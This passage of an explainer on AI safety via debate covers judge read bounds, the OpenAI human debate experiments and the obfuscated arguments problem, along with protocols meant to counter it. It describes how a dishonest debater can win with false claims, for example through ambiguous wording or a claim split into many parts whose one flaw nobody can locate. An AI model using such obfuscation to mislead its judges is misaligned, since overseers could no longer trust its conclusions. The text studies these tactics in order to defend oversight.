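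Letting the judge choose where to look at random, and be wrong up to a third of the time, barely reduces the reading required. For a function that depends on all n of its input bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a judge still needs at least log n − 3 reads. For each bit, they take two questions that differ only in that bit and have different answers. Alice argues honestly as if the "yes" question were the real one, and Bob argues honestly as if the "no" question were. The same transcript could then come from a debate about either question, with one honest debater in each case, so the judge can tell who is right only by reading the differing bit. For any given set of coin tosses, a judge with fewer than log n − 3 reads has fewer than n/8 places it could look. In at least seven eighths of the pairs, the two questions therefore look identical to the judge, and it gets one of them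 wrong. Its average error rate across the questions is at least 7/16, which is more than the third allowed.

On the odd-or-even question, coins can therefore save at most six reads. More generally, if a coin-tossing judge needs q reads and each debater writes k bits, a judge without coins needs fewer than q + log(2k + n) + 10 reads. The difference is not always small, but it is logarithmic when the debate has polynomial length, so coins don't let a judge limited to logarithmically many reads decide any new problems.

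### What the bound implies about circuits

Because DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3, a lower bound on the number of reads also gives a lower bound on circuit size. If someone proved that a problem needs at least log n + 6 reads, then log s would be at least log n + 3, and every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that such a proof would be a breakthrough, because the best known lower bound for any explicit problem in P was about 5n. Most functions need enormous circuits, but proving this for a specific function is very hard.

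That record applied only to some kinds of circuit and no longer stands. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the record at the time as about 5n for circuits without XOR gates and 3.1n for circuits with every kind of two-input gate. Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam then raised the 3.1n record to 3.5n, in work that *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) cites.

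In November 2026 the record passed every fixed multiple of n. On 24 November OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication whose second section implies a much stronger bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits the circuit bound to Weis and extends it to some versions of the satisfiability problem. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), proved the step to ordinary circuits in the proof-checking language Lean. For a list of 2^w entries with 2w bits each, N bits in all, every circuit needs more than

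(N·w^η − 3N)/4

gates once w is large enough, where η is some positive number. Since w^η grows without limit, this eventually exceeds 5N, 8N and any other fixed multiple of N. Nobody has extracted a value for η, though, and the crossover could be far away. If η were 0.1, w would have to be above 4 × 10^13 before the bound passed 5N.

A proof that some problem needs log n + 6 reads would therefore no longer improve on the best known circuit lower bound. A large lower bound on circuit size also doesn't imply that the judge must read many bits. In element distinctness, for example, suppose Alice says that the list contains a repeat. A circuit working alone would have to search for it, but Alice names the two positions, so a circuit only has to fetch those two entries and compare them. Fetching one entry takes fewer than 3N gates, so for a long list the whole check takes fewer than 8N. Alice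 writes out this check, Bob names a gate, and the judge reads about log N + 6 bits.

### A few sound bites

An older result seems to contradict the logarithmic minimum. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that if the debaters use the right format, a judge can read a few randomly chosen bits of the debate and know with near certainty who won. The number of bits stays the same however long the question is, and this works for every problem in PSPACE.

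The two results count different things.

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Condon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a bit of the question | Costs one read | Free |
| Reading a bit of the transcript | Costs one read | Costs one read |
| Coin tosses | None in the main model | About log n, with a separate count |
| Choice of where to look | After each bit | Before reading any of the transcript |
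| Wrong verdicts if the honest side plays well | Never | A false claim can win with limited probability |

The logarithmic minimum comes entirely from having to read the bits of the question. In the proof for coin-tossing judges, the judge can't tell two situations apart because it hasn't read the one bit where the questions differ. Condon and colleagues' judge knows the whole question before the debate starts, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Their judge also needs about log n coin tosses to pick a place in the transcript. In cross-examination, Bob tells the judge which place to check, and the bits the judge reads to learn the place count toward its total.

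A judge who reads random parts of a long transcript will normally miss a single lie. Condon and colleagues avoid this by making the players write each move in an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of two different moves differ in many places. One part of their code replaces a string with the parity of every subset of its bits. The string 01 becomes 0011, and 11 becomes 0110. The originals differ in one place out of two, and the encodings in two out of four. The encodings of any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their places, however long the strings are. Each encoding is exponentially longer than the original string, so they first use a polynomial code to break each move into very short pieces.

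After the debate, the player who argues for "yes" writes a proof that either an ordinary judge would have accepted the debate or the opponent broke the rules by writing something not close to any valid encoding. The judge checks this proof at a few random places. A true claim always passes if its defender plays correctly, while a false one passes at most half the time against a good opponent. Repeating the test ten times with new random choices reduces that chance to less than one in 1,000. Condon and colleagues also describe a judge who may answer "I don't know who won" but must never name the wrong winner, and debates with this judge can decide the same problems.

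Reading only a constant number of bits has limited appeal for a human judge. The judge still has to know the whole question, which could be a million lines of code, and the sound bites are bits of an algebraic code that mean nothing on their own. With cross-examination, the judge reads more bits, but they describe a single step that the judge can understand.

### What a read leaves out

Neither count includes the work of writing the transcript. In cross-examination, Alice writes a value for every gate and Bob has to check all of them. A transcript of a million bits is easy to store, but the definition of DQC also allows transcripts too long for any computer to store. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, shows that the judge can read only a constant number of bits without the debate becoming much longer. If a circuit of size s can define the ordinary debate, the length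 of his version is proportional to s, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas Condon and colleagues guaranteed only polynomial length.

The count is also based on the assumption that everyone already knows the circuit's wiring. To check gate number 613,204, the judge has to know what kind of gate it is and where its inputs come from. In a circuit of a million gates, looking this up means reading only about 40 more bits. Making sure that the whole circuit computes the right thing is harder. If the circuit contains a mistake, Alice can win with a false answer even though every gate would pass the judge's check.

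Most questions people care about have no agreed circuit, because nobody can write out human judgment gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgments as an open problem, along with opaque judges such as language models. Li and colleagues instead measure the judge's work by the number of questions put to a person. One such question may be a page long and take an hour to answer, so 23 human judgments could take far more work than reading 23 bits. If each "gate" in an argument were a claim that follows from two others, finding the disputed claim would take seconds, and the judge would spend nearly all their time deciding whether it follows from the other two.

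When the judge reads so little, a single misread bit can also change the verdict. Suppose the judge misreads each bit independently with probability 1% in the debate over 2^20 gates. If Alice is honest, misreading Bob's index does no harm, because the judge checks another correct gate. Only errors in the three values matter, and the judge misreads at least one of them about 3% of the time. If Alice has lied at one gate, any error in reading the index leads the judge to check a different gate, which passes, and Alice wins. The judge misreads at least one of the 23 bits in the index and values about 21% of the time. Random errors therefore favour the debater who writes out the computation, at least when that debater is lying.

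Reading every bit three times and going with the majority would take 69 reads and cut the 21% to less than 1%. It wouldn't help with systematic errors, where the judge makes the same mistake each time, and those need different remedies.

These theorems, like the PSPACE theorem, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic reading is still enough when the debaters' computing power is limited too.

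## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people, who, unlike the debaters in the theorems, can't always find a false step. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates and the rules that grew out of them. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that none of the rules had fixed what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake.

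### Icebergs and evasive answers

The debaters knew more physics than the judges. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

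At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the debates, often in a hurry. Debates stayed unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. When one dishonest debater was asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, the debater replied by asking what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered.

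The team therefore fixed the format. In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, or the ice and the air if the opponent denied that the water would spill.

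Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, which lets each debater question a copy of the other, saved at the moment of any earlier statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it sticks to one meaning, one of the two claims is false. If it answers at random, asking several times exposes a contradiction. A debater therefore has to commit to the whole argument in advance, much as Alice does when she writes out a computation and the judge checks one gate. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. Nobody can copy a person, so when an answer surprised the opponent, the human debaters could instead backtrack to the original statement and replay the debate from there.

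A later rule, which Beth Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), lets a debater give up a small part of their score to choose which claim is debated next. A debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach it and recover the points, but one who attacks a sound argument loses them because there is no mistake to find. The debate ends when neither debater is willing to give up points.

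### A number with unknown factors

These rules help a debater who knows where the mistake is, but sometimes a debater only knows that there is one. For example, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so a computer can establish that 8,051 is not prime without finding any of its divisors.

Suppose Alice says that 8,051 is prime anyway. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 is just under 90. Alice therefore makes four claims: that 8,051 has no divisor from 2 to 23, none from 24 to 45, none from 46 to 67 and none from 68 to 89. If all four were true, she would be right. Bob knows that at least one is false, but he has to find a divisor to say which. With a calculator he soon finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so the last claim is false.

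Barnes and Christiano use a much larger number, RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and comes from a public factoring challenge. A quick test again shows that it isn't prime, but its smaller prime factor could be almost any of about 2^1024 numbers, and neither debater knows which. Alice says there is no divisor in the lower half of this range and none in the upper half. Bob has to guess which half to dispute. Alice splits that half, Bob guesses again, and after about 1,024 rounds only one candidate is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it and finds a remainder. Alice was telling the truth about this candidate, as she would have been about nearly all the others. The judge has made no mistake, but Alice has won with a false answer.

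Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a related claim A that neither debater can decide and that has about a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so neither debater knows which. Alice can split each assertion again in the same way. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 parts, exactly one of which is false.

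Suppose Bob picks one part at random and the judge can check it perfectly. The part will always pass if Alice's whole argument is sound, but it will also pass 1,023 times out of 1,024 if her conclusion is false. After a pass, a judge who started at 50% should be only 50.02% sure that she is right. To have an even chance of catching the lie, Bob would need the judge to check 512 different parts. Barnes and Christiano point out that if that much checking were feasible, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human check everything.

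The payment rule doesn't help Bob either. He would have to pay in each of ten rounds for a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false part. If he declines, the debate ends sooner but still doesn't settle the question.

### Who should lose when nobody finds an error?

Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. This rewards obfuscation and punishes honest critics. If Bob correctly says that Alice's argument contains an error but can't point to it, he loses. Training debaters this way would teach them to keep quiet about any doubt they couldn't trace to a specific error.

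The opposite rule, under which Bob could win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, is just as bad, because he could say that about every long argument, including the sound ones. In the RSA-2048 debate, an honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test works, and a dishonest one can reply that the proof contains a mistake too hard to find. Declaring a draw would let dishonest debaters force one whenever they were about to lose. Barnes told Filan that she worried about this as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that always produced draws would be unusable.

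The later rules let Bob state exactly how much he doubts each part, and he can say, for example, that A has a 50% chance of being true but that B must be false if A is true. With 1,024 parts, however, his doubt about each one is only 0.1%. If Alice says a part is certainly true and Bob says it is 99.9% likely, the judge has to decide whose estimate is better. In the argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up for physics questions, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

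It is better for the judge to ask whether Bob would have found an error if there had been one. A mistake in a short proof should be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano accepted this and didn't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. They were more worried about physics, where honest arguments can also be long and a single error can overturn them. A reader of their post suggested holding a second debate about whether Alice's argument looked obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious only because, after working on many physics problems, they find that one approach feels messier than another. The expert may be right to trust that feeling, but a layperson can't check it.

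We don't know how often this would happen in practice. In one early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where water flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Her honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

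Barnes and Christiano later wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. But Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written and looked over a number of such arguments, but hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. The factoring example alone shows that the guarantee fails for debaters with limited computing power. The human debates are weaker evidence, and suggest only that the failure may be common in ordinary subjects.

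### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) restores the guarantee for a smaller set of questions. As in the cross-examination of circuits, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. The steps must be detailed enough that people could check them all if they had the time, and the judge needs to ask a person at most one question to check a step.

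The new theorem limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. If the argument has T steps and each question to a person is at most ℓ bits long, the honest debater needs O(T log T) time and the judge needs O(ℓ log T). The name "doubly-efficient" refers to these two limits. The number of human answers needed does not grow with T, and the dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. A similar theorem covers the halving game. If the computation takes T steps and S bits of memory, the honest debater again needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(S log T).

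Alice can't hide an error here because Bob can check every step himself. He can repeat the mechanical steps, and the theorem assumes he can predict the human answers that make up the rest. In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice would have to write a line for each of the roughly 2^1024 possible divisors, and no computer could store that transcript.

In the example of the literature review on caffeine and learning, the procedure is a plan written in plain language. Alice has to search for studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse the data. She records the evidence for each decision. If Bob objects that she was wrong to drop a study, people only have to look at that study.

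Alice can also come up with the plan herself. She first writes down a proposed solution and a justification for it, together called a witness, and the debate is then about whether the witness passes every check. The amount of work required hardly changes, but this doesn't count the work of finding the witness, which the theorem assumes an honest Alice already has.

After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate but stop asking people. They would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob didn't object. Bob's silence would then be the main evidence for the answer, and it is good evidence only if he could have found a mistake if there were one.

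### When people disagree

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider human answers that are random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice has to state these probabilities, which lets her tell many small lies. Suppose a procedure asks people 1,000 questions and returns "yes" if any answer is "yes". If nobody would ever say "yes", it should always return "no". But suppose Alice claims that each answer has a 0.1% chance of being "yes". Each claim is almost right, but together they make the procedure return "yes" 63% of the time.

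To rule this out, the theorem requires a form of stability. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. In the example, K is about 1,000. If the procedure picked one of the 1,000 questions at random and returned its answer, K would be about 1.

The debaters then go through the procedure one step at a time. At each step, Alice states the probability p that the next answer is "yes". To draw the answer, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The answer is "yes" if the result is at most p. If either debater chooses at random, the result is random too, so the other can't steer it.

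Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to p. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with p. Bob wins if the gap is too large, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never objects, the last answer in the transcript decides the debate.

If the full procedure gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, the honest side wins at least three fifths of the debates, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The project *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that a slightly different version of the protocol is correct.

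The number of human answers needed is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T, but it is huge. With K = 1, the judge has to detect a gap of 1/600, and the published protocol requires asking people the disputed question about 20 million times. With K = 10, the figure is about 2 billion. Even at K = 1, running the whole procedure with real people would take fewer answers unless it contained more than about 20 million questions. The theorem shows that the number of answers needn't grow with the length of the argument, but it doesn't yet provide a practical way to use a panel of human judges.

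### Knowledge with no written argument

Doubly-efficient debate covers questions whose answers have a polynomial-length argument that people could check in full. A draft law is an example. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) recalls how the New York official Robert Moses gained great personal power by placing a few key phrases in laws that legislators passed without understanding. An opponent with the same legal skill could have pointed to those phrases, so the legislators would have needed to read only those.

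Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time could establish only conclusions in the class MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use randomness and occasionally be wrong. Doubly-efficient debate stays within that limit, but people don't have to check the whole argument.

An AI system may know some things that it can't support with an argument a layperson could check. Barnes's example is a rule of thumb that a model learned because it kept working during training. In principle, Alice could say how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and Bob could dispute one half. But neither model would remember how the rule did on each example, so neither could debate it well. Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't,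 in a reasonable time, write out a full argument that a layperson could check.

A model's shortcut is still a computation, so someone could break it into steps that people can check, with only a polynomial increase in length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this but points out that the polynomial could be n^100, so a shortcut of ten steps might take 10^100 steps to write out.

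Brown-Cohen adds a second oracle to study such shortcuts. The first oracle still gives human answers, while the second gives the debaters' own quick answers, including some to questions that people can't answer. Either oracle can return "I don't know". The debaters can expand any quick answer into steps that people can check. If an argument uses 1,000 quick answers and each expands into 1,000 steps, writing everything out takes a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes only the 1,000 quick answers, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands that one, for a total of 2,000 steps.

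This saving depends on Bob knowing which answer to dispute. Alice can make up answers when the debaters' own oracle returns "I don't know". If one of her 1,000 answers is false, Bob may need all of them expanded to find it, which brings the total back to a million steps. This is the obfuscated argument problem again, even though people could check every step if someone wrote them all out.

Brown-Cohen suggests letting Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the factoring example, Bob can multiply two large primes he chose and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know that a certain range contains no divisor, and Bob knows it contains one, he can continue the debate on that question and win. If the copy says it doesn't know, he has to go back to Alice's original argument. For this to work, Bob must be able to invent questions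 whose answers he knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones.

Bob can't plant an answer in some questions. A cryptographic hash function turns a string into a short code in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose a question gives a string x and asks for a second string w such that x and w together hash to one fixed code. Bob can't plant an answer because he can't find a suitable w either. But if each question can have its own target code, he can choose x and w first and use whatever code they produce.

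A reader objected that the fresh copy of Alice could always say "I don't know". The reply was that the protocol would need some guarantee that the planted and real questions were similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to state such a guarantee usefully. The discussion offered more hope for milder cases, such as a request for the best plan, where Alice gives the best answer she has found so far but could improve it with more work. In those cases, a developer could give one debater more computing time, then the other, and see whether the verdict changed. Later work, including prover-estimator debate and the protocol by Li and colleagues, instead requires Alice's argument to hold even if a few of its parts contain errors.

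## Which arguments can be settled by checking a sample of their parts?

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and everyone agrees that the majority decides. At least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and in that case someone who checks ten of the 66 at random will find a wrong one at least 96% of the time. But a single wrong step ruins a proof with 99 steps, and someone who checks ten steps at random will find that step only about 10% of the time.

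Two newer protocols use this difference to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false part. Both require Alice to make an argument that still holds if some of its parts are wrong. In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, while in the protocol by Li and colleagues he picks parts at random.

### Bob gives odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Before the rounds begin, Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true. A random draw marks the claim true with that probability and false otherwise, and Alice gets a small prize if the mark matches her answer.

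1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. After each one, a random draw marks that subclaim true or false, and Bob can take the earlier marks into account.
4. The rule combines the marks into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability, and if she said "too high", she receives the reverse. Bob loses whatever she gains.
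5. Alice picks one subclaim to be the current claim in the next round.

The stakes rise each round. At the last level, a person answers the question, and that answer replaces the marks.

Suppose Bob says the main claim is 10% likely, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply that the main claim is 90% likely, she gains 0.9 nine times out of ten and loses 0.1 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.8. Alice profits on average when Bob's probabilities contradict each other and she can predict whether his number for the main claim is too high or too low compared with what his subclaims imply.

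Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob lost because he couldn't find it. Here he gives each subclaim a 90% chance overall of being true, and uses the earlier marks to make sure that exactly one comes out false, which fits his view that the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, if she says "too low" she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, and she can improve on it only by finding the false subclaim herself.

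In a forum post, Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but neither the author nor the reviewer can say where. The reviewer can refuse to put much trust in any part of it without finding a specific bug.

For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every fixed Alice has a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, meaning that no bet she can compute earns more than a chosen small amount on average over the questions. They construct these probabilities by first making every combination of answers equally likely, then repeatedly finding a bet on which Alice would profit and adjusting the probabilities to reduce that profit. The number of adjustments doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are.

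Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The procedure shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training would still have to find him. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(2q) for q subclaims. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about 4 × 10^59 for 99, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

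Bob must also be at least as capable as Alice. A commenter on the forum post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### How much error can an argument absorb?

Bob's new freedom puts an honest Alice at risk. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can give the same estimates as before, assigning each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and marking exactly one as false every time. These estimates are consistent with calling her conclusion false, yet he is off by only 10 percentage points on any subclaim. The protocol protects her only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion.

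An argument is ρ-stable if Bob, starting from the true answers and changing the overall probability of each subclaim by at most ε, can never change the probability of the conclusion by more than ρ × ε. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the conclusion is that most of them do, and ε is 1%. Bob's best plan is to pick 17 of the 66 at random and say that none of the 17 supports the claim. He can do this 3.9% of the time without lowering the probability for any one paper by more than 1 percentage point, so ρ is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, he needs to pick just one of them at random. He can do that half the time, so ρ is 50.

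The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error here. Its definition limited how far Bob could change the probability of each subclaim given the earlier marks, and so missed errors that come in groups. In the example with 66 papers, once one paper is found to be false, the chance that others are false is far above 1%. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. The main text of the July 2026 version still gives the old definition, but the proofs in its appendix use the corrected one.

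In those proofs, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 4, the argument has three levels, and Bob's opening probability is off by 0.64. Errors can grow by at most a factor of four from a subclaim to the claim it supports, so to stay consistent Bob must be off by at least 0.16 on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim. Over the next two rounds his error can shrink to 0.04 and then to 0.01, when a person answers and Bob loses 0.01 at full stakes. The opening prize was 1/256, so his false opening saved him only 0.64/256, or 0.0025. If he contradicted himself earlier, he would lose at least as much in total.

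An honest Alice with a stable argument therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. She also has to know the right answer to every subclaim. In the other direction, every fixed Alice has a Bob who holds her average to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as Bob's computing power allows. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is right on 90% of questions earns at most about 0.9/256 against that Bob, and would earn 1/256 by always telling the truth. In principle, developers could read her accuracy off her average score. A score of 0.9/256 says nothing about which tenth of the answers is wrong, however, and it means little if training has produced a weak Bob.

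### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano, was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate. But she commented on the forum post that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for this family of methods. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. She added that it doesn't solve the examples in their original post.

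Irving agreed with her. He hoped to run more debates between people and to build datasets that test for obfuscation, because he thought most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, was less ready to concede. He suggested that most people who knew about the problem hadn't realised that it need only make honest debaters lose some debates, and that the result should matter to them.

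Pfau is right that the theorem adds something new, a guarantee that dishonest arguments lose on average even if Bob doesn't find the flaw. But Barnes's point about usefulness holds, because an honest Alice who has only delicate arguments still loses.

Barnes saw two possible ways around the problem of obfuscated arguments. First, they may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most of what debaters know can be supported by a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a better protocol might recognise when debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In an ordinary proof that a primality test works, for example, debaters can use mathematical concepts to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have nothing similar to help them check a list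 of ranges that might contain a divisor.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof but the judge doesn't, and the question is whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

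### Evidence that fails together

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a way to make arguments stable, adapted from John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Wherever an argument relies on one human judgment, Alice replaces it with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for the same point. The theorem in the main text uses the older definition of stability, but majority votes also help under the corrected definition. If all 99 pieces of evidence agree, Bob has to reverse 50 of them to change the result, so ρ is 99/50, or just under 2. By contrast, an argument that depends on all 99 being true has a ρ of 99.

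The recipe works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that each is very likely to point the right way even when others don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking the human judges more of the same questions cannot establish independence, because it depends on how the evidence was produced. For example, three papers may all support a claim because they used the same faulty dataset. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could accurately say if they are independent, and whether there are other ways to achieve stability.

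This assumption affects safety as well as usefulness. If Alice has no stable argument, she loses, and no false claim gets through. But replacing a judgment with a vote changes the question from "is this true?" to "does most of this evidence support it?". If the evidence shares a flaw, the debate can correctly conclude that most of it supports a claim even though the claim is false.

The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* calculates how much correlated errors can weaken a body of evidence. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 99 pieces is almost never wrong. If all the errors come from one shared blind spot, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. Checking the pieces one by one would show the same 1% error rate in both cases. Even if the correlation between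 errors is only 0.01, the average of any number of pieces varies at least as much as the average of 100 independent pieces. The note concerns the 2025 construction and has had no expert review, but it only gives a concrete example of a gap that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already identified.

### Bob draws lots

Li and colleagues keep the stability condition and drop the betting. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true, and Bob chooses one to pursue. He needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, which he can work out from the combining rule and Alice's answers without estimating anything about the subject.

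A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse the conclusion. When she says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping, with fractions of blocks allowed. Three whole blocks of 17 fit into the 66 papers, with 15 papers left over. Allowing fractions of blocks uses up the remainder and gives 66/17, or about 3.9.

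Formally, each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight possible:

ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large or small as possible within limits that are themselves sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and whenever a best solution exists the two have the same best value. Here the dual puts weights t_i of zero or more on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

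ρ = min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob can put a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 supporting papers and none on the other 33, for a total of 66/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. Spreading block weights evenly over all sets of 17 supporting papers gives the same total, so neither solution can be improved. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of those 50 is a sensitive block by itself and ρ is 50. The corrected form of ρ-stability is the same condition worded differently, so the two protocols cover the same arguments.

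The designer fixes a limit on ρ before the debate. If the ρ of Alice's split exceeds that limit, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the sum of the weights. For the 66 papers, this means picking one at random.

Suppose Alice's current claim is false, and let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Her answers lead to her conclusion, since she would otherwise have lost already. Correcting the answers in B would reverse the conclusion, because the true answers give the true conclusion. So B is a sensitive block, and its weight is at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim in B, even though he doesn't know which subclaims are in it.

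If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the chance that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = 1/ρ^d.

A person then answers the last question, and a false answer from Alice doesn't match the person's. The bound holds for every false claim and every strategy Alice might use, including one she changes after seeing earlier passes.

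In the halving game, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2 and Bob does no better than he would by tossing coins. He gains nothing from sampling when every part is essential. At the other extreme, if Alice rejects a general claim because of a single counterexample, the counterexample is the only sensitive block and Bob always goes to it.

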